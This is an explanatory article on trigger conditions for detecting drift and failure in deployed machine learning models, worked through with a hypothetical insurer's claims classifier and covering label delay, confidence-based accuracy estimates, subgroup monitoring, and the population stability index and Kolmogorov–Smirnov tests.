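# Trigger conditions for drift and failure in monitored machine learning systems

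## Drift, failure and the parts of a trigger condition

A trigger condition is a rule that turns measurements of a machine learning model into an action, such as alerting an engineer, returning to an earlier version of the model, or retraining on newer data. Organisations need such rules because a model that is accurate at release may not be accurate six months later. A change in customers' habits or a renamed database column upstream can make the model's answers less accurate without changing their format.

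A model is a function whose parameters a training algorithm has fitted to past data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources. It distinguishes the model from the machine learning system around it, which consists of the data sources, the code that prepares the inputs, the servers, the application that uses the predictions and the people who run the system. Deploying a model means running it on live data inside such a system.

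Most deployed models do not learn during use. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) describes the common production pattern as a model "frozen between explicit retrains". A team trains the model on a batch of past data, releases it as a fixed file and leaves it unchanged until the next release. A fixed file is easy to test before release and easy to restore if the next version performs poorly, but it does not reflect anything that changed after its training data ended. Some systems instead update the model after every case with a known answer.

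A hypothetical insurer uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to predict whether a claim is payable. The classifier scores 200 claims a day from 14 inputs, including the type of damage, the repair estimate and the age of the policy. It normally misclassifies 10% of claims, or 20 a day. An adjuster settles every claim, and the insurer learns the true outcome 7 days after the prediction.

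Monitoring here means storing the 14 inputs and the prediction for every claim, adding the true outcome (the label) when it arrives, and recording technical data such as response times and server errors. At any time, about 1,400 claims have a prediction but no label yet. The technical data alone are not enough because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, a machine learning system can stay available and return valid responses, with no software error, while its predictions get worse (a silent failure).

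### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Write x for the inputs and y for the correct answer. P(x) is then the frequency of each combination of inputs, P(y) the frequency of each correct answer, and P(y|x) the probability of an answer given the inputs. The joint distribution ties them together:

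P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines drift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between two points in time. The difference can come from a change in any factor of that distribution, such as P(x) or P(y | x).

A stormy month changes P(x). Suppose that car claims normally make up 80% of the total and the classifier errs on 5% of them, while water damage makes up 20% and the classifier errs on 30%. The overall error rate is then the usual 10%. If storms double the share of water damage to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, although the error rate for each type of claim is unchanged. If the storms had brought more car claims instead, the overall error rate would have fallen. A change in P(x) can also have little effect on accuracy. In a public dataset of card transactions,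 Dasari found that 190 of 428 inputs had shifted between the first and second half, with no consistent loss of accuracy.

P(y) changes if more policyholders send in claims that their policies never covered. If the share of non-payable claims rises from 15% to 30% while payable and non-payable claims each look the same as before, P(x|y) is unchanged, so by Bayes' rule P(y|x) must change. The odds that a given claim is non-payable rise by a factor of 2.4, so a claim whose inputs used to imply a 30% chance of being non-payable now has a 51% chance. The best guess for that claim is now non-payable, but the frozen classifier still predicts payable.

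P(y|x) can change while the inputs stay the same, as when the insurer stops covering windscreens. Twenty windscreen claims still arrive each day with the same 14 inputs, but all of them have gone from payable to not payable. The classifier used to get 19 of the 20 right and now gets 19 wrong, so total errors rise from 20 a day to 38, or 19% of claims. The change can't be detected from the inputs, at least until customers hear of the new terms and stop sending windscreen claims, which changes P(x) too.

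The literature has shifted on how often such combined changes occur. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set them aside as rarer than the pure cases and, at the time, impossible to solve. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, treat them as a separate type called "mixed drift". Their example is card fraud when shoppers and fraudsters change their behaviour at the same time.

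Papers name the types of drift inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "covariate shift" for a change in P(x) alone, "prior probability shift" for a change in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed, and "concept shift" for a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that others use "concept shift" for any abrupt change, and gives "data drift" and "concept drift" as common names for changes in P(x) and P(y|x), respectively. In the table of synonyms in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), "concept drift" means either a change in P(y|x) or a change in the joint distribution. Before buying a tool for "concept drift detection", it helps to ask which distribution it checks for changes.

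Drift also differs in its course over time. Abrupt drift replaces the old state with the new one at a single moment, as with the windscreen terms. Gradual drift takes a while, and many authors divide it further. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "gradual" only for a transition in which an old and a new process coexist, and "incremental" for a single process that changes a little at each step. If garages switch one by one to new estimating software, the drift is gradual, because the insurer receives a mixture of old-style and new-style estimates in which the share of the new style slowly grows. If repair prices rise by a fraction of a percent each week, the drift is incremental. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as when frost damage returns every winter.

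Gama and colleagues distinguish drift from outliers, one-off deviations such as a single odd day, which call for no adaptation. The two look alike on the first day, and Khan and Sadaoui note that a new state has to remain stable for some time before anyone can tell it from noise.

### Failure events

If the feed that supplies repair estimates starts sending zeros, P(x) changes abruptly and by a large amount. A test that compares today's inputs with last month's will detect the change, even though cars still cost the same to repair. A breakdown with a definite cause, such as a broken data feed or a faulty release, is a failure event, and the remedy is to fix what broke. Retraining would do harm, because a classifier fitted to claims with zero estimates would learn to ignore the estimate and would be the wrong model once the feed recovered.

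Such breakdowns are common. *AI Total* (2021), which describes a monitoring system for security models, reports that the data pipeline is often the first point of failure and that a sudden drop in incoming volume can mean the system collecting the data is down. An error rate cannot detect this drop because it is calculated only from data that arrives. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) similarly argues for tracking P(x) and P(y) because a marked change in either can indicate an engineering bug.

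*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) calls the two cases "natural" and "unnatural" drift, and illustrates how hard they are to tell apart from the numbers alone. In its example, page visits by younger users drop suddenly in the data that feed a model of customer loss. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have skewed the traffic temporarily, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or a silent change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case somebody has to repair the pipeline. All three causes produce the same alert, so the engineer needs evidence from outside the model, such as error logs and the marketing calendar, to tell them apart.

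Drift and failure differ in their cause, but authors don't all draw the line between them in the same place. Gama and colleagues' example of abrupt drift is a sensor in a chemical plant being replaced by one with a different calibration. An engineer who could recalibrate the new sensor would call that a fault.

### The parts of a trigger condition

An initial policy of "retrain if accuracy drops" would be useless if applied literally to the insurer's daily figures. With 200 claims a day and an error rate of 10%, chance alone gives the daily number of errors a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2, so accuracy varies between about 86% and 94% with nothing wrong. It would be lower than the day before on roughly 47 days in 100, and the insurer would retrain almost every other day.

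A workable rule has three central parts, which *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines formally: a window Ω of the W most recent cases, a statistic S = f(Ω) computed from that window, and a threshold θ. The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds θ. The function f is the detector, which may be as simple as an average or as elaborate as a two-sample statistical test. The rule also includes the input signal, a reference for interpreting S, and provisions for what happens at and after the alarm.

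The signal is the data that monitoring supplies, such as errors, predictions, input values or counts of missing data. The window sets how much of the signal to pool, measured by number of cases or by time. A window of 1,400 claims covers 7 days at 200 claims a day, but only 3.5 days if a storm doubles the traffic. A longer window reduces random variation but dilutes a recent change with older data.

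The kinds of drift the rule can catch depend on the reference. Suppose the insurer's error rate climbs by half a percentage point a week. Each week looks normal compared with the week before, because chance alone moves the weekly figure by about 0.8 points. By the tenth week, the rate is 5 points higher than in the first months after release, far more than chance would explain. But a rule with a fixed reference will flag every winter's frost damage as new unless it compares that winter with the previous one. Naveed and colleagues treat reference and threshold as separate decisions because changing either can change the conclusion drawn from the same measurement.

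A persistence rule requires the threshold to be crossed in several consecutive windows, which guards against a single odd day. This protection is weaker when windows overlap. Two 7-day windows of 1,400 claims each that end on successive evenings share 1,200 claims, so the second crossing only weakly confirms the first.

A rule should also name the action to take when an alarm fires. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists investigation, pipeline repair and retraining as the actions that alarms prompt in practice. An alert alone does not repair anything, and Naveed and colleagues count a technique as a response only if it changes the system or starts a change. They find that observation and alerting are largely automatic, while people still do much of the investigating and responding.

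After an action, the same rule must not immediately fire again on data from before the action. In Dasari's simulations, no retraining can start while another is under way, which serves as a short cool-down. The insurer needs a longer cool-down because, on the evening after a new classifier goes live, every claim with a known outcome was scored by the old one. The first 7-day window containing only the new classifier's predictions is complete on the 14th evening.

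The reset determines what the rule discards after it fires. CUSUM adds up deviations and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. In the version that Gama and colleagues give, the sum returns to zero after each alarm. Khan and Sadaoui's general algorithm empties its store of recent data after retraining. The reference may also need replacing, because the new model will have its own normal error rate.

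| Part | What "retrain if accuracy drops" leaves undecided | One complete answer for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Accuracy on which claims? | Errors on all claims with known outcomes |
| Window | Over a day, a week, a thousand claims? | The latest 7 days with known outcomes |
| Reference | Lower than what? | The 10% error rate of the first three months |
| Detector | How do the errors become one number? | Error rate in the window minus the reference |
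| Threshold | How large a drop? | More than 3 percentage points |
| Persistence rule | For how long? | Three evenings in a row |
| Action | Retrain on which data, and after what checks? | An engineer checks the feeds, then retrains on recent claims |
| Cool-down | How soon may the rule fire again? | On the 14th evening after the new model goes live |
| Reset | What carries over? | Nothing: empty window, newly measured reference |

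The windscreen change takes effect on day 1, and the error rate on each day's claims rises to 19%. The first outcomes under the new terms arrive on the evening of day 8. The window then covers one day under the new terms and six normal days, and its error rate is 11.3%. That rate reaches 12.6% on day 9 and 13.9% on day 10, when it first crosses the threshold. The rule triggers the alarm on day 12, unless chance makes it earlier or later. By then the classifier has scored 2,400 claims under the new terms and made 216 more errors than usual. Seven of the twelve days are label delay, which changing the threshold cannot shorten.

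The alternative to such a rule is a scheduled response, an action that starts at fixed times or after fixed amounts of data, whatever monitoring shows. The insurer might retrain on the first Monday of each month, or after every 6,000 claims.

An event-driven response is an action that starts only when measurements meet a trigger condition. The rule in the table produces this kind of response, and it might go a whole year without firing.

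Both are in wide use. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that teams often rely on fixed schedules or fixed drift thresholds, and describes both as simple but brittle. The timing of the check is separate from the timing of the response. The insurer's rule runs on a schedule, every evening, but any retraining it starts is event-driven.

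## What a trigger can watch

The most direct signal is the model's error rate on cases with known outcomes, because monitoring exists to catch errors. Every other signal is available sooner but measures something that only sometimes accompanies errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes this trade-off for two common families of methods. Error-based methods detect drops in performance but need known outcomes, while methods that compare data distributions work without them but may detect shifts that don't affect performance.

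### Errors and label delay

An error rate rises whether a storm, new policy terms or a broken feed causes the model's mistakes, but only if it counts the right errors. In the card-fraud data that Dasari examined, 3.5% of transactions are fraudulent, so a model that flagged nothing would be right 96.5% of the time. For hospitals, *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends clinically meaningful measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases the model finds) and positive predictive value (the share of its flags that are correct).

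The drawback of error-based triggers is label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of the correct answer. In the windscreen example, the first outcomes affected by a change on day 1 arrive on the evening of day 8, so the trigger can't fire for at least 7 days. The end of windscreen cover causes 126 extra errors in that time. A five-day disturbance is over before the first affected outcome arrives, and retraining then would fit the classifier to conditions that have passed.

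Labels can take much longer than seven days to arrive. The healthcare roadmap mentions models that predict death within six months. A hospital using one has to wait until July to check all of its January predictions. In Dasari's simulations, labels arrive immediately, and he expects a delay would make error-triggered retraining perform worse than he measured.

### A small audited sample

A team can sometimes get labels early. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) mentions asking an expert for the correct answer on a portion of the cases. The insurer could have a senior adjuster decide a few claims on the day they come in. The adjuster must pick them at random, because auditing only the doubtful claims would overstate the error rate.

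Suppose the insurer wants to tell an error rate of 15% from the usual 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the change. The standard sample-size formula for a proportion gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.10)]² ≈ 252

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two chances. So the insurer needs about 250 audited claims, and should raise the alarm if the classifier got more than 13% of them wrong. Smaller changes cost far more: telling 12% from 10% takes about 1,470 claims.

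Auditing 50 claims a day gives an answer in about 5 days. Auditing 25 a day takes about 10, which is pointless because the ordinary outcomes for 400 claims from after the change are in by the evening of day 9. An audit also helps only where an expert can determine the correct label early, which is possible for an X-ray but not for whether a patient will die in the next six months.

### Performance estimated without labels

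Most classifiers attach a score to each prediction, and several methods estimate accuracy from those scores. The simplest, average confidence, needs calibrated scores. For example, 70% of predictions with a confidence of 0.70 should be correct.

1. It takes past claims with known outcomes and fits a curve that converts the classifier's raw scores into the observed share of correct predictions.
2. It uses the curve to give each new prediction a calibrated confidence.
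3. It averages these confidences over the day's claims. The average is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the calibrated confidence is 0.95 for every car claim and 0.70 for every water-damage claim. On a normal day the average is (160 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.70) / 200 = 0.90. When storms double the share of water damage, it falls to (120 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.70) / 200 = 0.85. This implies an error rate of 15%, which matches the true new rate and is available on the first evening, a week before any outcome is known. Chance also moves the daily average confidence less than the daily error rate, by about 0.7 percentage points compared with 2.1.

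Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which the company NannyML includes in its monitoring software, extends the idea to sensitivity, positive predictive value and similar measures. If the classifier rejects a claim that has a calibrated 80% chance of being non-payable, the claim adds 0.8 to the expected number of correct rejections and 0.2 to the expected number of wrong ones. CBPE uses the sums of these fractions to estimate each measure.

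*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which replaces the average with a count.

1. The insurer sorts past claims by confidence and looks for the threshold below which the share of claims equals the known error rate. If the classifier got 140 of 1,400 past claims wrong, and its 140 least confident predictions all have a confidence below 0.66, the threshold is 0.66.
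2. It counts how many new claims fall below the threshold. If 210 of the next 1,400 do, the estimated error rate is 15%.

The 140 claims below the threshold need not be the 140 that the classifier got wrong. Only the totals have to match, and they have to keep matching at the same threshold after the data shift. ATC also needs finely graded scores. If every claim had a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.70, there might be no threshold that cuts off 10% of them. Coarse scores are probably why ATC was off by 22 to 28 points in one of Kivimäki and colleagues' experiments. That experiment used a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose confidence is a share of votes among a few similar past cases.

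The evidence is mixed on whether ATC or average confidence estimates accuracy better. Garg and colleagues report that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, mainly on image and text data. Kivimäki and colleagues tested both on synthetic tabular data in batches of 500 cases, which is closer to what a monitoring team has. For two boosted-tree models, average confidence stayed within about 1 point of the true accuracy, roughly the error expected from chance at that batch size. In the experiment with a straight boundary between the classes, ATC's error for the same models grew to about 6 points as the shift increased.

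*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) tested the methods on 959 combinations of model and dataset from US census data, in batches of 2,000 cases. It measured each method's error in multiples of the random variation in a batch's accuracy. Assuming that accuracy had not changed since testing gave an error of 1.62, compared with 1.58 for ATC and 1.08 for CBPE. The no-change assumption would have scored about 0.8 if accuracy had been stable, so CBPE removed much of the avoidable error and ATC almost none. Two of the synthetic study's four authors and three of the census study's four work for NannyML, so an independent replication would be useful.

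Average confidence misestimates accuracy when the classifier loses its calibration, which can happen even if P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose half of the claims with a confidence of 0.80 come from cities, where the classifier gets 90% of them right, and half from the countryside, where it gets 70% right. If the city claims stop, the classifier gets 70% of the remaining ones right, but the old calibration curve still gives 0.80. In an extreme case from Kivimäki and colleagues, a logistic regression had to separate two classes with a straight line when the true boundary was a circle. Its calibration was almost perfect before the shift, but under the strongest shift its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, and average confidence was off by about 27 points.

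Białek and colleagues propose a repair called PAPE. A second classifier learns to tell past cases from current ones, and its output shows how much more common each kind of past case has become. PAPE then weights the past cases accordingly and refits the calibration curve. This reduced the error on the census data from 1.08 to 0.97. Weighting can't help with a kind of claim that has no past examples.

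All these methods also assume that P(y|x) has not changed, which is false in the windscreen case. The inputs stay the same, so the frozen classifier's scores do too. Average confidence stays at 0.90, and 10% of claims still fall below the ATC threshold. Both methods therefore estimate an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 19%. PAPE does no better, because the current inputs match the past ones and reweighting has no effect.

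Garg and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method, because unlabelled data cannot determine accuracy without assumptions about the shift. For example, suppose a classifier rejects every claim that the customer reported late and accepts the rest. Of 100 past claims, 20 were late, 12 of them non-payable, and 80 were on time, 8 of them non-payable, so the classifier was wrong on 16. Now 30% of claims come in late, and the same unlabelled data are consistent with two different error rates. If P(y|x) is unchanged, the new error rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. If instead non-payable claims have become more common but P(x|y) is unchanged, meaning that the late share is the same as before among both payable and non-payable claims, then the non-payable share must have risen from 20% to 40%, and the error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%.

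Kivimäki and colleagues therefore advise using confidence-based estimates only where nobody expects P(y|x) to change. This condition is hard to meet. They used synthetic data partly because every dataset in a recent benchmark of real shifts in tabular data contained such a change.

### Outputs and inputs

A simpler signal is the distribution of the model's outputs, such as the share of claims the classifier rejects. It needs neither labels nor calibration. If the insurer's classifier normally rejects 30 claims a day, the count varies by about 5 by chance, so a rise to 50 is noticeable the same day. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a medical imaging method that uses shifts in a model's predictions to detect changes in how images are acquired.

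A frozen classifier gives the same output for the same input, so the distribution of its outputs can change only if the distribution of its inputs does. A trigger that watches outputs therefore also misses the windscreen change. Unlike one that watches inputs, it isn't set off by input changes that leave the classifier's output the same. But a rise in rejections could mean either that more claims are non-payable or that the classifier is rejecting good ones.

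The distribution of inputs is the broadest statistical signal and is available just as early. But as Białek and colleagues point out, a distance between old and new inputs gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on performance. A 20-point rise in the share of water damage raises the insurer's error rate by 5 points and a 20-point fall lowers it by 5, but a distance that adds up the changes in shares is the same for both.

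Checking each input separately can also miss changes in how inputs relate to each other. For example, repair estimates and vehicle ages may each keep their old distribution while high estimates move from new cars to old ones. *Modyn* (Böther, Robroek and colleagues, 2025) found that the Hopsworks platform checks individual columns of tabular data, and that existing platforms more commonly trigger retraining when the deployed model's performance drops.

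### Operational checks

Operational checks cover the system around the model. They test whether each expected field is present and has the right type (the schema), how many values are missing, how many claims arrive and how long a prediction takes. A check can run on every record and raise an alarm within minutes. It often needs no statistics, since a column is either present or missing. A schema check would still pass a feed that sends zeros, because zero is a valid number. The insurer therefore also needs a limit on the share of zeros.

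These checks should run before label-free estimates. A broken feed changes the recorded inputs but not the claims, so it changes the relation between inputs and outcomes that the estimates rely on. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that most work on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and it studies cases where a population change and a data fault happen together. A feed that fails during a storm would be an example.

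For three changes that begin on the morning of day 1, the earliest useful evidence differs by signal:

| Signal | Storms double the share of water damage | Windscreen cover ends | Repair estimates arrive as zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on all labelled claims | Day 8 or later | Day 8 or later | Day 8 or later |
| Audit of 50 random claims a day | About day 5 | About day 2 | Within days, if errors rise |
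| Label-free estimate | Day 1 | None while the same claims arrive | Day 1, but the figure is unreliable |
| Distribution of outputs | Day 1, if rejections change | None while the same claims arrive | Day 1, if the classifier relies on the estimate |
| Distribution of inputs | Day 1 | None while the same claims arrive | Day 1 |
| Operational checks | Only if volume jumps | None | Within minutes |

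### Harmless and harmful drift

Inputs can drift without consistently harming performance, so a team that retrains whenever they drift may do so needlessly. Dasari examined both drift and performance while looking for datasets on which to compare retraining rules. One candidate was IEEE-CIS, a set of 590,000 card transactions. He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each input's cumulative distribution in the first and second halves of the data. At p < 0.001, 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Yet the loss of performance was absent or inconsistent when he repeated the comparison at different points in time, and he dropped the dataset.

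Sample size is probably part of the explanation. If the tests used both full halves, a gap of about half a percentage point between two cumulative distributions would be enough for p < 0.001. A shift that small would be highly statistically significant but make no difference to any decision. Large shifts can be harmless too. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) gives the example of new data far from the model's decision boundary, on the correct side. If the insurer receives many more claims for obvious, fully covered hail damage, the model's inputs shift a lot but its error rate falls.

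The error signal was no easier to use on this dataset. Because fraud is so rare, the error stream was very volatile, and ADWIN, a detector that looks for a change in the average error, used its entire retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports the opposite result on fraud data. The transactions may be the same, since its training sets of 354,324 and 59,054 cases are about 60% and 10% of 590,000. Every model it evaluated got steadily worse over four successive periods. Its tests found no significant change in P(y|x), so it attributes the decline to the inputs. That doesn't rule out a change in P(y|x), and fraudsters do adapt. The two results are still compatible, because Dasari used a linear classifier and split the data in his own way, and whether a shift does harm depends on the model as well as the shift.

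In a simulation, it is easy to make a model fail without any drift in its inputs. In Dasari's synthetic benchmark, ten inputs come from the same normal distribution throughout, so an input monitor would have nothing to detect, but the rule that assigns the labels changes abruptly halfway through. Accuracy was about 76% before the change. Afterwards, a classifier that wasn't retrained was right in only 48.9% of cases, no better than guessing between two classes.

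When a deployed model's performance declines, there are usually several causes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* followed a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. Between 2016 and 2021, the score's sensitivity and positive predictive value fell and its false positive rate rose, and the changes were pronounced during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study links the decline to changes in patients' characteristics and to a drop in how often the predicted outcomes occurred. An input monitor might have detected the change in patients, but it could have detected the drop in outcomes only to the extent that the drop altered the recorded inputs.

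A decline is easier to explain afterwards than to predict, and published figures on how often an input alarm precedes a real loss of clinical accuracy are hard to find. Until a team has measured this for its own model, an input alarm is a reason to audit some cases but only weak evidence that the model needs replacing.

### Groups hidden by the average

An average can stay within its limits while the model fails one group badly. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 200 daily claims come from one small region, and a change in local building rules raises the error rate there from 10% to 40%. Total errors rise from 20 a day to 23, or 11.5% of claims. That is well inside a limit of 3 points above normal, so the alarm would probably never fire. Tracking the region's errors separately would show about 28 in a week instead of 7.

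Medical models can fail on some groups of patients while performing well on others or overall. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one participant described a model that performed very well on a certain group but did not work on other subgroups. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) cites a study of chest X-ray classifiers that missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one minority group, even though the overall AUC was above 0.90. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

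They also cite a risk score that rated Black patients lower than comparably ill White patients because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. An error-based trigger could have missed this even with a separate error rate for each group, because a monitor that uses cost as the label counts a low score for a sick patient with low bills as correct.

Splitting the signal makes each sample smaller. At 10 claims a day, the region takes 25 days to supply the 252 claims the insurer needs to tell 15% from 10%, and the label delay adds another 7 days. Measuring sensitivity takes longer because, as Roy and colleagues stress, only the positive cases in the smaller group count. If 15% of the region's claims are non-payable, 252 of those take 168 days to arrive. Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups, each tested at a 5% false-alarm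 rate, at least one will raise an alarm in 64% of the rounds in which nothing is wrong.

A subgroup monitor that raises no alert is therefore hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons for a clean result: there is no disparity, the check covered the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. In their synthetic benchmark, whether a gap reached significance depended heavily on its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect in that group. Reporting this minimum next to each group's error rate would let the insurer tell a region with no problem from one with too few claims.

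## How detectors turn measurements into alarms

Detectors process cases either in batches or one at a time. Batch detectors wait for a complete set of cases, such as a day's claims, and compare it with a reference window. They suit inputs and model outputs, which arrive in bulk and without labels. Running detectors update a total after every case, so evidence accumulates across days. Teams mostly apply them to errors, because a small rise in an error rate takes hundreds of cases to detect.

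### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how much two sets of cases differ in their distribution across the same bins. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the most widely used measure of population change in credit risk modelling, where a bank compares its current borrowers with those whose data it used to build a scoring model. The calculation for one input has three steps.

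1. Divide the input's range into bins, usually so that each bin holds the same share of the reference data.
2. Find the share of current cases in each bin.
3. For each bin, multiply the difference between the two shares by the logarithm of their ratio, and add up the results.

With p for the reference share and q for the current share of bin j, the formula is

PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) × ln(q_j / p_j)

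The two factors always have the same sign, so no bin can contribute less than zero, and a gain in one bin can't cancel a loss in another. Suppose the insurer divides its repair estimates into fifths, using the first three months as the reference, and the latest 200 claims contain more expensive repairs than usual:

| Repair estimate | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(ratio) | Contribution |
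|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.0693 |
| Second fifth | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.0144 |
| Middle fifth | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth fifth | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Highest fifth | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.135 |

A broken feed gives a much larger value. If every estimate arrives as zero, all claims fall into the lowest bin and the other four are empty. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the version that Potgieter and colleagues give skips empty bins, and the PSI is 0.8 × ln 5 ≈ 1.29. Some software instead puts a tiny share into each empty bin, which gives a higher PSI.

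Whether a PSI of 0.135 should raise an alarm depends on which cut-offs the insurer adopts. Potgieter and colleagues trace the best-known pair, 0.10 and 0.25, to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who also named the index. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. Lewis did not derive these numbers from a statistical test or from how much a shift of a given size harms a model.

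The origin of the third customary cut-off, 0.2, is less clear. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* treats 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as severe. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, calls 0.2 the standard industry setting but does not derive it. A table with a PSI of 0.22 would therefore count as a severe shift under Minitab's convention, but as a shift to investigate under the other.

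None of the three cut-offs depends on the number of cases. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use 0.10 and 0.25 without considering the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Those rates can be calculated. With n current cases and B bins, n × PSI follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed and the sample is large. This treats the reference shares as exactly known, which is a fair approximation when the reference window is much longer than the current one.

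The PSI for the table above is 0.135, and n × PSI is 27. This is well above 9.5, the value that n × PSI would exceed by chance 5% of the time with five bins. If the same shares came from only 40 claims, the PSI would still be 0.135, but n × PSI would be 5.4, a value exceeded by chance about a quarter of the time.

The number of bins matters as well, because the average PSI without any change is about (B − 1)/n. For a day's 200 claims, that is 0.02 with five bins and 0.045 with ten. If the insurer checked all 14 inputs every evening against a cut-off of 0.1, and the inputs were independent, chance would raise an alarm on about 0.7% of evenings with five bins and 22% with ten. (Minitab states that PSI tends to rise with sample size, but the random part of it falls.)

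Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 cut-off on a million simulated datasets per setting. With 50 cases, ten bins and no shift, PSI exceeded the cut-off, indicating that a new model was needed, 23.6% of the time. With 500 cases and a true PSI of 0.1, it did so only 0.03% of the time. The researchers treat both results as evidence against the fixed cut-off, but the small-sample result is stronger evidence. On Lewis's scale, a true PSI of 0.1 only just merits an investigation, so the PSI measured in a large sample should rarely exceed 0.25 in that case.

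Singh ran a similar test on 14 features of a census dataset, with ten bins, a cut-off of 0.2 and 30 simulated days without drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200. By the chi-square formula, chance alone would produce about 7 alarm days with 100 cases in evenly filled bins, and small-sample error is not large enough to explain the difference from 29. Features with rare values, which leave some bins almost empty, probably explain much of it. Whether Singh's advice to use PSI only above roughly 200 cases holds therefore depends on how the bins are filled.

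Potgieter and colleagues propose a test with an explicit tolerance. The monitoring team sets how far a bin's share may move before it matters, say 5 percentage points, and the test raises an alarm only if the data are hard to explain by a shift within that tolerance. Its statistic is n × Σ (q_j − p_j)² / p_j. For the shares in the table, this gives 25 with one day's 200 claims and 175 with a week's 1,400. The corresponding 5% critical values for a 5-point tolerance are about 27 and 104, so the day's claims fall just short of an alarm and the week's easily trigger one. The insurer still has to choose the tolerance, but a claims manager can judge "5 points in any fifth" more easily than a threshold of 0.25.

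### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

PSI ignores the order of the bins. If the current shares in the table were 10%, 30%, 15%, 25% and 20%, the index would still be 0.135, although estimates would no longer have moved steadily upwards. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the order and needs no bins. For every amount x, it takes the share of estimates at or below x in the reference data, F_ref(x), and in the current data, F_cur(x). Its statistic is the largest gap between them:

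D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

At the upper edges of the first four bins, the cumulative reference shares are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the cumulative current shares are 10%, 25%, 45% and 70%. The largest gap is 15 percentage points, so D is at least 0.15. With the reordered shares, the largest gap at a bin edge would be 0.10.

For continuous data and large samples, the 5% threshold for D is

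1.358 × √(1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the numbers of current and reference cases. With 200 current claims and the 18,000 claims of the first three months, the threshold is 0.097, and a gap of 0.15 exceeds it. Unlike a fixed PSI cut-off, this threshold adjusts to the sample size, but it shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, which is probably part of the reason why so many inputs in Dasari's card transactions had shifted significantly without consistent harm.

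The KS test checks one input at a time. If the insurer runs it on 14 independent inputs every evening at the 5% level, at least one test will raise a false alarm on 51% of evenings. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.36% per input. This raises the threshold for D from 0.097 to 0.126, so the shift in the table would still raise an alarm, but a gap of 0.11 no longer would.

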